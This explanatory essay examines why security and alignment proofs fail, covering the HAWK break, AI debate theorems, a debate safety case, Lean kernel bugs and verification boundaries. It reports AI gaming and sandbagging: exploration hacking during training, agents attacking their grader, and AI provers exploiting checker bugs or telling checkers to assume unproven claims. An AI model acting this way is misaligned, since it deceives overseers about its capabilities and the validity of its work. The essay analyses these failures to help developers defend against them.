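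Channels can also combine, even if each interface on such a list looks safe by itself. Researchers had long known that power use reveals secrets. Many processors adjust their speed according to how much power they draw, so differences in power can show up as differences in running time. A developer might have missed this by dismissing power use as a risk because the attacker couldn't attach a probe.

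Kang and Kim say that a proof moves the risk to four places. One is the match between the model and the machine, which is the only one of the four that developers have to check again for each deployed system.

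## Testing the assumptions

A proof can have the right specification, a complete model and no mistakes, and still give no security because its hardness assumption is false. Reading the proof won't reveal this, so somebody has to attack the problem that the proof relies on.

In July 2026 this happened to HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, had asked for such schemes in 2022, and HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years. The Hacker News reports that it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine that reached the third round in May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

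### The problem behind HAWK

A lattice is a grid of points that repeats forever, like the crossings on a sheet of graph paper. Two arrows are enough to describe a flat grid, because every point can be reached by taking a whole number of steps along each arrow. Many different pairs of arrows describe the same grid.

In a toy version of HAWK, the secret key might be the arrows (3, 2) and (4, 3). The public key gives their squared lengths, 13 and 25, and their dot product, 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18, which fixes the angle between them. An attacker has to find whole-number arrows that match these three numbers. The attacker can sign messages with any match, so (2, 3) and (3, 4) would also work.

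This is easy in two dimensions because there are only a few ways to write 13 and 25 as sums of two squares. HAWK-256, the smallest version, uses 512 dimensions, and known methods need exponentially more work as the dimension grows. Cryptographers call this problem lattice isomorphism. HAWK uses a structured form of it, in which the secret key is a two-by-two table of polynomials. The structure keeps the keys small and makes signing fast.

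### The symmetry that Mythos Preview found

HAWK-256 uses polynomials in a number ζ whose 256th power is −1. Replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power, so 3 + 5ζ + 2ζ² becomes 3 − 5ζ + 2ζ². This swap, called τ, is a symmetry of the number system because multiplying two polynomials and then swapping gives the same result as swapping both first and then multiplying.

The attack looks for the matrix V that turns the secret key B into its swapped version τ(B). Nobody can calculate V directly without knowing B, but *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that V satisfies equations whose coefficients all come from the public key. The solutions form a new lattice with 256 dimensions instead of 512, and V is one of its shortest vectors. Once attackers have V, they can construct a working signing key. The hardest step is finding shortest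 vectors in 129 dimensions, whereas the same technique applied directly to the key would need 257.

Two other researchers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that such a symmetry would make HAWK much easier to break. At the time they said their result didn't affect HAWK, because nobody knew whether it had a symmetry that an attacker could find.

| Version | Purpose | Earlier estimate of work | New estimate |
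|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Real use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | Real use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

For HAWK-256, the work fell by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. Anthropic's code is expected to recover a key in under four hours on a 96-core server. It checks the key by using it to sign a message and confirming that NIST's reference software accepts the signature.

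Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem, but the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%, and the two versions meant for real use are still impractical to attack. The designers withdrew HAWK anyway, because restoring its security would have meant doubling the parameters, which would have removed its advantage over its competitors.

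### A hard problem with easy instances

The attack on HAWK didn't show that its security proof was wrong. According to *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote and the cryptographer Matthew Green posted online, the lattice isomorphism problem also remains hard in general, but the instances that HAWK generates have a symmetry that most others lack. A different choice of number system would remove this symmetry, and the attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardizing. SIKE, another candidate for standardization, failed in a similar way in 2022, and breaking it took an hour on a laptop.

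Factoring has easy instances too. If a badly written program picks two primes that are close together, such as 101 and 103, the public key is 10,403. The next square number is 102² = 10,404, which is larger by 1. The key is therefore 102² − 1², or (102 − 1) × (102 + 1), which gives both primes. The same method works on close primes that are hundreds of digits long. A reader of a security proof should ask whether the problem is hard for the keys that the system actually makes.

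NIST's reviewers had asked that question about HAWK. In their report on the second round, they encouraged more work on the lattice problem within HAWK's number system and noted that earlier techniques didn't seem to apply there. They had identified the right assumption, but too few people had tried to break it. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Green (2026) points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Green also thinks that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, even RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

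Attacks can also depend on doubtful assumptions. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover HAWK keys in polynomial time. This attack would be far more damaging, but it depends on four unproved heuristics from number theory.

### How much confidence survival gives

Failed attempts to break an assumption are stronger evidence for it if they would probably have succeeded had it been false. If a developer thinks an assumption has a 10% chance of being false and a review finds no flaw, that chance falls to about 5% if the review had a 50% chance of finding a real flaw, and to about 1% if it had a 90% chance.

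Two years of expert review was evidently less likely to find HAWK's flaw than people assumed. Mythos Preview found it for about $100,000 in computing costs, working with a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. One of its agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. AI therefore exposes false assumptions sooner, and a long record of surviving review before 2026 is weaker evidence than it used to be. An assumption that survives a serious AI search deserves more confidence, at least until a better model is available.

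The same model made much less progress against the AES cipher. It made an attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which no attacker could obtain. Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up better than public-key systems because designers can make such ciphers messy on purpose. Public-key systems need a neat mathematical structure, which may contain a shortcut.

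### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice-based US standards for encryption and signatures. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), a new algorithm solves some of the problems behind these standards faster than earlier methods, but it needs a large quantum computer and is faster only for very large keys. A panel of 21 experts found that, for current keys, the algorithm would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. An MIT cryptographer quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) said the quantum computers would have to be "larger than the Earth".

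An attack that is faster in theory can be slower in practice. The panel describes the new algorithm as quasi-polynomial, meaning its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)². For n = 1,024, the new attack is far slower, taking 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for the old one. It is far faster when n = 16,384, taking 2³⁹²⁰ steps compared with 2¹⁶³⁸⁴.

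NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic still considers them among the strongest available, but the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family that both standards use. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) calls the weakening slight. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. Moving fast seems right despite the new results, because quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic curves much more than the results threaten structured lattices.

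### What a proof about AI debate assumes

People could attack the unproved assumptions of alignment proofs just as they attack hardness assumptions. The theorems about AI debate are a good example because their assumptions are unusually explicit.

Debate is meant for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Training rewards the debater who wins. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims, then splits one of those, and so on until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. The main difficulty is obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

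Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both of them that she is wrong. But Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To win, Bob has to keep picking a range that contains one, which amounts to factoring the number. He can't do that, so he loses even though he knows that her argument is false.

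*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob, the estimator, the easier task of assigning a probability to each smaller claim. Alice, the prover, then has to point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she tries the same trick inside that range, Bob will be off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so hiding the flaw gains her little.

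Their main theorem shows that an honest prover can win if two assumptions hold on nearly all questions:

- Provability: the prover can correctly answer every smaller question that its argument raises.
- Stability: small errors in the smaller answers have little effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

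For example, suppose two-thirds of studies support the claim that a drug works. A quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4. A mathematical proof with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, because an error in any one step invalidates the proof.

The required reliability can be extreme. In one version of the result, a fully trained prover will be right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions if each assumption fails on at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them, where d is the number of levels in the debate. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels, each assumption can fail on at most about 2.4 questions in a million. Confirming that one assumption meets this limit would take about 1.2 million test questions without a failure.

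Developers may not have to test stability this way. The theorem also shows that a dishonest prover gains little against a good enough estimator, even if both assumptions fail. An unstable argument therefore makes the debate less useful but not less safe. Developers could also tell that training had failed if the prover's average reward was low.

But the theorem shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can use that procedure on the questions debate is meant to answer. Training would have to find the estimator some other way.

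An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of an error in each answer, so anyone who had tested the original assumption would have tested the wrong one.

### Which of these assumptions people can test

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how a theorem like this could become part of a larger argument. Their sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The safety case makes four claims:

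1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The next table lists the assumptions behind these claims and tests for them. Buhl and colleagues proposed some of the tests, and others follow from the definitions.

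| Assumption | Test possible now | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does not avoid good strategies during training | Train the estimator further against a fixed prover and see if the prover's reward falls | Whether both are holding back |
| Obfuscated arguments lose | Stage debates about problems with a known hidden flaw | Whether real research questions behave the same way |
| The prover can answer its own smaller questions | Check samples in mathematics or programming | Fields where nobody can check the answers |
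| Arguments are stable | Change some of the smaller answers and see if the conclusion changes | How many useful questions have a stable argument |
| People judge the final small questions correctly | Compare their judgments with known answers | Shared biases in fields without known answers |
| The AI that stands in for human judges copies them accurately | Compare it with real judges | Whether it misleads people on purpose when nobody is checking |
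| A few bad actions can't do serious harm | Attack the datacentre and try to sabotage research with few actions | Methods that the testers didn't think of |

The first assumption is the hardest to test. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They list several ideas, such as training models to exploration hack and checking which methods catch them. They also leave blank the part of their diagram meant for evidence of stability, and call the whole argument "not strong with current techniques".

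Experiments have so far covered only a small part of this list. Debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when everyone knew roughly the same things. Most of the experiments used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates with few levels.

The last assumption also depends on how the errors are distributed. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in each of 100 runs, an average error rate of 1% allows 1,000 bad actions, which could all be in the same run. Continued training is meant to prevent this by checking every action and correcting the agent often, so a developer should measure the error rate within each run as well as the average across runs.

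### A hash function without collisions

Some assumptions can be shown to be false without an experiment. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that even an AI with "infinite intelligence" couldn't make a machine such as a car carry out a forbidden command. A small program between the AI and the car checks every command against rules that people have approved. Digital signatures prevent the AI from replacing the program or the rules.

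The signatures rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. People sign the hash of the approved rules. Before loading a rule file, the program computes the file's hash and compares it with the signed one. The proof assumes that

hash(x) = hash(y) if and only if x = y

No hash function with a fixed output length has this property. SHA-256, which the researchers use in their prototype, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. There are 2²⁵⁷ files that are 257 bits long, so some of them must have the same hash. The text of *Governable AI* allows for a tiny chance of such a collision, but the formula doesn't, and the proof relies on the formula to conclude that the program and rules in the car are the ones people approved.

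Taken literally, the theorem is about hash functions that don't exist, because the axiom contradicts the fact that hashes have a fixed length. A proof checker given both would accept a proof of anything, including that the car obeys forbidden commands.

Formal analyses often assume that hashes have no collisions, because this keeps the proofs short and collisions in a good hash function are extremely hard to find. The axiom can be made realistic fairly simply, by assuming only that nobody can find a collision with a feasible amount of computing. The theorem could then become something like a reduction, showing that any AI that gets a forged rule file accepted has either found a collision or broken the signature scheme. For SHA-256, finding a file with the same hash as an existing one by brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the AI also writes the file that people approve, it can search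 for a harmless version and a harmful one that share a hash, which takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

The repaired theorem no longer covers an AI with unlimited computing power, which could try files until one matched. It also doesn't support the claim by Wang and colleagues that even an infinitely intelligent AI would have to try every key to break a cryptographic system. Mythos Preview found a shortcut instead of trying every HAWK key, and greater intelligence makes finding shortcuts more likely.

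Even so, the repaired hash assumption is one of the safer premises in the paper. The proof also assumes that people can write rules that make every command acceptable in every situation, which is much more doubtful.

### Whether alignment has a standard assumption

Omohundro advises people who want provably safe AI to handle assumptions as cryptographers do. Cryptographers have shown that many of their constructions are secure if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They treat the existence of these functions as an extra axiom. Omohundro recommends making as few unproved assumptions as possible and standardizing them so that people can test them in many contexts.

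Suppose 20 systems each depend on a different assumption, and each assumption has a 5% chance of being false. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that at least one is false is about 64%. Now suppose all 20 systems depend on the same assumption, which has survived so many attacks that we estimate only a 1% chance that it is false. There is then a 1% chance that all 20 systems lose their guarantees together. Sharing one assumption is better if any single failure would be a disaster, but worse if people need some systems to keep working whatever happens. Designing each system so that its guarantee holds if either of two assumptions is true can reduce the risk of a shared failure.

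Alignment doesn't have a standard assumption of this kind yet. The closest may be that people judge small, clear questions correctly. Debate depends on it, as do several other proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people. But nobody has stated it precisely enough to say what would refute it, and people's judgment has well-known biases.

The assumption that a model isn't exploration hacking is more precise, but developers would have to test it again for each new model. The model could also deliberately make the assumption false, whereas an attacker may discover that factoring is easy but can't make it easy. Omohundro raises a similar concern about physics, where some derivations assume that particles move independently before they collide. A powerful enough AI might control matter so precisely that this was no longer true, though Omohundro thinks this is unlikely.

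Alignment researchers could at least invite attacks, as cryptographers do. HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 as a deliberately weak target, and anyone could check a claimed break by running the code. Alignment researchers could publish models that secretly hold back on certain tasks and challenge others to identify them. They could also publish arguments they believe are stable and offer a prize for a small change that reverses the conclusion. Until many capable people have attacked targets like these and failed, a developer whose proof relies on debate should set its doubt about the proof's assumptions well above the illustrative 1% used earlier.

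## Checking the reasoning and the proof checker

An assumption can look safer than it is because a second proof, about the assumption itself, contains a mistake. In *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing*, Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues (2007) proposed two digital signature schemes for the messages that tell internet routers how to reach other networks. Each of the many organizations that handle such a message would sign it, so one short signature has to cover all the signers. In the second scheme, a signer's identity, such as a range of IP addresses, serves as the public key.

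The paper supported the second scheme with two theorems. The first, a reduction, showed that anyone who can forge signatures can solve a problem called M-LRSW. This problem was new, so nobody had tried to solve it. The second theorem, which had a four-page proof, stated that M-LRSW is hard for any solver that uses only the operations available in every suitable group.

Hwang, Lee and Yung then solved the M-LRSW problem with two queries and elementary algebra in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme* (2009). With two signatures from the same signer, anyone could forge that signer's signature on any message. MIRI also cites this case, but it names the other scheme in Boldyreva and colleagues' paper, ordered multisignatures, which they never had to withdraw.

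### A forgery from two answers

In these groups, an element works like a number in a sealed box. Anyone can add two boxes or multiply a box by a known number, but nobody can look inside. In M-LRSW, the solver has boxes containing two fixed numbers, u and v, but never gets the secret s. The solver can send any nonzero number m to a helper, who picks a new random number r and returns three boxes containing mru + s, rv + s and r. The solver wins by producing a correct set of three boxes for some m it didn't ask about.

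Suppose the solver asks about 2 and 6, and wants to forge the answer for 3.

| | First box | Second box | Third box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for 2 | 2r₁u + s | r₁v + s | r₁ |
| Answer for 6 | 6r₂u + s | r₂v + s | r₂ |
| Forged answer for 3 | 3ru + s | rv + s | r |

The solver gets the second and third boxes of the forgery by averaging the ones above them, which makes r equal to (r₁ + r₂)/2. The first box is three quarters of the first box for 2 plus one quarter of the first box for 6, which gives 1.5(r₁ + r₂)u + s = 3ru + s. The secret s is unchanged because the weights add up to one. Dividing by 2 or 4 is possible because all the arithmetic is modulo a prime.

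The four-page proof overlooked such averages. It described every expression a solver could build from its boxes, then argued that none was a correct new answer. One step, which starts "One can check", is the claim that the solver's r must come from a single answer, plus at most a known constant. The average of r₁ and r₂ is a counterexample. For groups of the usual size, the theorem implied that a solver would need about 2⁸⁰ steps.

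People disagreed about what had failed. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, thought the attackers had used special features of the group that the theorem didn't allow for, which would have meant the model was incomplete. A commenter who signed as "adam o" and wrote as one of the paper's co-authors replied that the attack works in every group and that the proof was flawed. Koblitz and Menezes, in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*, also found that the attack works in any group. The algebra above supports this, since it uses only addition and multiplication by known numbers.

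Hwang and colleagues pointed out that the reduction was correct. The scheme failed because its assumption was false, and the only reason to believe that assumption was the mistaken theorem.

Probably few people had read those four pages closely. Koblitz and Menezes complained of their "cumbersome notation and turgid formalism". Lipton thought a theorem becomes trustworthy when other people teach it, use it and find new proofs of it, which happens to few theorems in cryptography. One commenter objected that cryptographers have proved the field's central results again and again, as rigorously as in any other part of mathematics. Both can be true, but a new alignment proof about one company's system would be much more like the neglected papers than the central results.

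Boldyreva and colleagues later withdrew the scheme and published a replacement with a new assumption and proof. They warned that the new assumption wasn't particularly natural either.

### What a proof checker repairs

No sound proof checker would have accepted a proof of the 2007 theorem, because the theorem was false. Someone trying to formalize the published proof would have got stuck at "One can check", where the checker requires an actual argument.

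In Lean, people and AI systems write proofs with the help of programs that search for steps and fill in details. These programs produce a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each one follows from Lean's rules. The kernel should reject any bad step, so people need to trust only the kernel, even if the other programs are large and full of bugs.

In a 2005 mailing list comment that MIRI quotes in full, Yudkowsky said that a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten because "there are no independent sources of failure". With a proof checker, long and short proofs depend on the same rules and the same program. If each step of a proof on paper has a one in 10,000 chance of error, as assumed earlier, a proof of ten thousand steps has a 63% chance of containing a mistake.

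Yudkowsky's remark was about an AI that rewrites its own code and proves each rewrite correct. Over thousands of rewrites, even a small chance of error in each proof would add up. The remark also applies to proofs that nobody will read, such as most of the 180 million lines Claude wrote about open-source libraries.

All this depends on the checker's code applying the rules correctly. During 2026 people using AI models found several cases where Lean's code didn't.

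### The Lean bugs of 2026

Logicians write "False" for a statement that can never hold. As with the contradictory hash axiom, a checker that accepts one proof of False can be made to accept a proof of any statement, including that an AI system is safe. The table lists five bugs that allowed proofs of False.

| Fixed in | What the kernel got wrong | Who found it | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
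| 4.32.1 (22 July) | A hostile program running alongside the kernel could trick it | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Lean's separate tool for untrusted proofs was safe |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | It never checked some parts of a definition | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | One shared the bug, and another had a different one |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | Its answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Two caught it |
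| 4.34.0 | It skipped a safeguard when it couldn't classify an expression | Selsam, with the same models | One also accepted the false proof |
| 4.34.0 | A counter overflowed | Selsam, with the same models | Those not built on Lean's runtime were safe |

The first was the least serious. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a program running in the same process as the kernel could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways. Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources, was not affected.

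The second bug also got through comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean accepted Kumar's proof that some positive number never reaches 1, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel.

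skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the explanation from Lean's developers. For certain definitions, Lean's kernel builds an auxiliary definition and checks that instead. Some parts of the original disappeared along the way, so the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check those parts, but it had an unrelated bug, which was that it didn't verify a type name in another kind of expression. The false proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the place where Lean's kernel didn't look.

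Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had ported that part from Lean's code.

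The release notes for version 4.34.0, from Lean (2026), describe the other three. Lean's kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test can miss a real equality but never reports a false one. To save time, the kernel stored past results and chained them, so if it had found that A equalled B and B equalled C, it treated A and C as equal even if a direct test would have missed that equality. The result depended on which pairs the kernel had tested before. A crafted input exploited this to create a definition that contradicted itself. Nanoda and a newer checker, lean-inductive-models, caught both false proofs built on this bug.

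The fourth bug let users extract data from proofs. Lean's kernel must prevent this because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical. If one proof contained the number 0 and another proof of the same statement contained 1, extracting the numbers would make 0 equal 1. When the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a statement, it treated it as if it weren't one and skipped this safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it.

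The last of the five is most relevant to Yudkowsky's remark, because only a very large object could trigger it. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it could overflow after a few billion references, and the kernel could then free memory it was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this led to a proof of False. Triggering the bug took a lot of memory but not many steps, since a short proof can make the kernel compute an enormous number. Lean now limits the size of such numbers.

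The kernel also depends on code that its developers didn't write. According to Lean's release notes, older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, have bugs that can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. Bugs elsewhere in Lean can also make it accept bad proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting an absurdly short proof of that theorem because of a flaw in a function that cuts up strings of text. The security company found the flaw while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6.

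These are all mistakes in programs, and none of them shows that Lean's logic is inconsistent. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. The three bugs in the September release all need a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician who writes an ordinary proof in good faith is very unlikely to hit one. Yudkowsky's remark is still close to true for that mathematician, but relying on it is much less safe for someone who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI.

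### The verification boundary

A sound kernel also doesn't help with code it never checks. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code that has a checked proof and code that people trust without one. The paper examines libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company it calls "CE Labs". It reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in code without proofs and four in the specifications and proofs themselves.

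One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, because code put bytes in the wrong order on some processors. Another was in hpke-rs, which numbers its encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returns to zero and the library reuses old numbers. One of the ciphers it supports hides each message by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits that depends on the key and the message's number. If two messages share a number, an attacker can combine their ciphertexts to cancel out the stream and start working out both messages.

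In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied for the company after Kobeissi published the first of these findings. Bhargavan wrote that bugs in such projects repeatedly turn up in the unverified parts, such as code for a particular processor or the wrappers around verified functions. Users still have to trust the compiler, the proof checker and the tool that translates the code for it. Bhargavan admitted writing one of the bugs and said that libcrux was a young library with more proofs to come, but also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invited people to look for some.

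Kobeissi's company answered with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which describes three. All of them concern ML-KEM, the US encryption standard based on lattices:

- The specification rounds numbers incorrectly. When ML-KEM expands a single bit, 0 should become 0 and 1 should become 1,665. The specification gives 832 and 2,496, because somebody had copied a constant from the function above.
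- The specification leaves out a step of the encryption, so it adds two polynomials written in incompatible forms.
- A lemma, a small theorem used in a larger proof, states that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. They actually range from 0 to 4,095. This looks like another copying mistake.

In the first two cases the code was right and the specification was wrong, the reverse of the FrodoKEM error. Trying to complete the proofs would have exposed these errors, because nobody can prove that correct code matches an incorrect specification. The checker would also have rejected the false lemma, but by default the build accepted the proofs in these parts of the library without checking them. The lemma's module was on a list of slow modules, and Symbolic Software found no automated build that ever turned on checking for that list. The library's documentation nevertheless marked the module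 as fully verified, and the lemma remained there for almost eleven months.

Bhargavan replied that Cryspen reruns its proofs automatically and that every change must "reverify all the code" before it is merged. That doesn't fit with what Symbolic Software found in the build files. Symbolic Software sells security audits and the dispute was bitter, but readers don't have to trust either side on these findings, because they can check the rounding with a calculator.

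Bhargavan was right that most of the problems are outside the verification boundary, where nine of Kobeissi's thirteen cases fall. The statement about verified code holds only if "verified" means that somebody ran the proof against a correct specification, and users couldn't have known for which parts somebody did. Kobeissi found the same kinds of boundary failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs routinely.

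An AI system would also have this kind of boundary. Suppose a developer proves that a gate blocks every action its policy forbids. Other code translates the AI's proposed action into the gate's format, loads the policy and sends approved actions to a machine. If that code has no proof, a bug in it can let a forbidden action through even though the theorem about the gate is still true.

### When an AI writes the proof

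A person's honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to fit a bug in the checker, but an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one. If training rewards the system for each accepted proof, a proof that exploits a bug gets the same reward as a real one and is often much easier to find. In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's agents attacked the program that graded them before they attacked anything else.

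A bug in the proof checker can have a large effect on a reader's confidence in a proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a safety claim is false and asks an AI to prove it. The AI looks for a real proof first. If it doesn't find one, it may exploit the bug, whether or not the claim is true.

| Chance of finding a real proof if the claim is true | Chance of exploiting a bug if there is no real proof | Chance that an accepted claim is false |
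|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in 4.5 million |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

In the first row, the prover is honest and the developer can almost ignore the checker. In the last row, the checker's approval reduces the developer's doubt only from 10% to 9%. Useful alignment theorems are likely to be very hard to prove, so the last row may be close to the truth. A developer in that position can't put the doubt about the reasoning anywhere near the 0.5% used in the earlier table.

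An AI may not need a bug in the kernel to get a misleading proof accepted. Philipp's agents told their checker to assume what they couldn't prove. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign for whole numbers to mean multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's build and an extra checking tool both accept the proof, and the list of axioms shows nothing odd. Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0", which doesn't reveal the new definition.

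Similar tricks work one step earlier, where a tool translates ordinary code into the checker's language. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five insecure cryptographic programs that exploit gaps in hax, the translation tool that Cryspen uses. Each compiles, passes its functional tests and translates without a warning. In some, the translated version behaves differently from the program people would run. Others use built-in ways of telling the checker to accept a claim without proof. Kobeissi wrote them to demonstrate the problem, but an AI that tries many variants and keeps whatever passes could end up with similar programs.

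AI also helps the defenders, since people working with AI models found and reported the bugs in the table. Another advantage of a shared checker is that once its developers fix a bug, anyone can run old proofs through the new version and see which fail. With the 2007 paper, by contrast, somebody had to find the mistake by thinking about it and then write a new proof by hand.

### How to check the checking

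A developer who relies on a machine-checked proof should take the following four steps, each of which addresses a failure described above.

1. Run the proof through several independent kernels. Comparator, according to Lean's *Comparator*, can use nanoda in addition to Lean's own kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list further kernels and a public site where anyone can submit one for comparison. Kernels that share code can share bugs, as lean4lean did, so at least one should come from a different team and run without Lean's runtime. All of them should be up to date, and they should run on a machine that the AI can't reach. The developer should keep the exported proof and check it again whenever one of the kernels gets a fix.

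2. List the axioms and other unproved statements that the proof uses. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. Anything else on the list is an extra premise that somebody has to defend. In other systems, the developer should search for commands that accept a statement without proof. The list doesn't reveal a redefined plus sign, so a person should write the theorem and its definitions in a separate file that the AI can't change.

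3. Rerun all the proofs at every build, including the slow ones. The build should fail if any module is accepted unchecked. A simple test is to add an obviously false lemma to each module and confirm that the build rejects it. If some proofs take too long to run after every change, the developer can run them overnight and treat the new version as unverified until they finish.

4. Publish the verification boundary. For each component, users need to know which property has a proof, which specification the proof uses, and which compilers, libraries and hardware it takes on trust. The build should generate this list from the proofs it has just run, because people forget to update one that they write by hand. Whatever is outside the boundary needs ordinary testing and review, and the list tells testers where to start.

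## Deciding whether an imperfect proof is worth having

Checking a proof in all four ways takes a lot of work and still leaves some doubt about its premises. A developer could put the same work into testing, monitoring or a simpler system, so it matters how much safety an imperfect proof adds. Cryptographers have argued about this since at least 2004, when Koblitz and Menezes posted the first of their critical papers, but they have rarely tried to measure it.

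### The argument over designing for a proof

In *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* (2007), Damgård accepted most of the facts that critics of security proofs relied on, including that the proofs rest on unproved assumptions and that many reductions are inefficient. Damgård still concluded that the only reasonable approach is to design systems with the aim of giving them a reduction.

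An imperfect proof is worth having mainly because it can rule out shortcuts that designers overlook. In Damgård's experience, design errors usually let an attacker avoid the hard problem instead of solving it. Bleichenbacher, for instance, read messages encrypted under PKCS #1 without learning how to invert RSA. If PKCS #1 had come with a reduction from inverting RSA, even an inefficient one, any efficient attack would have given an efficient way to invert RSA, so such a shortcut could have existed only if RSA was easy to invert.

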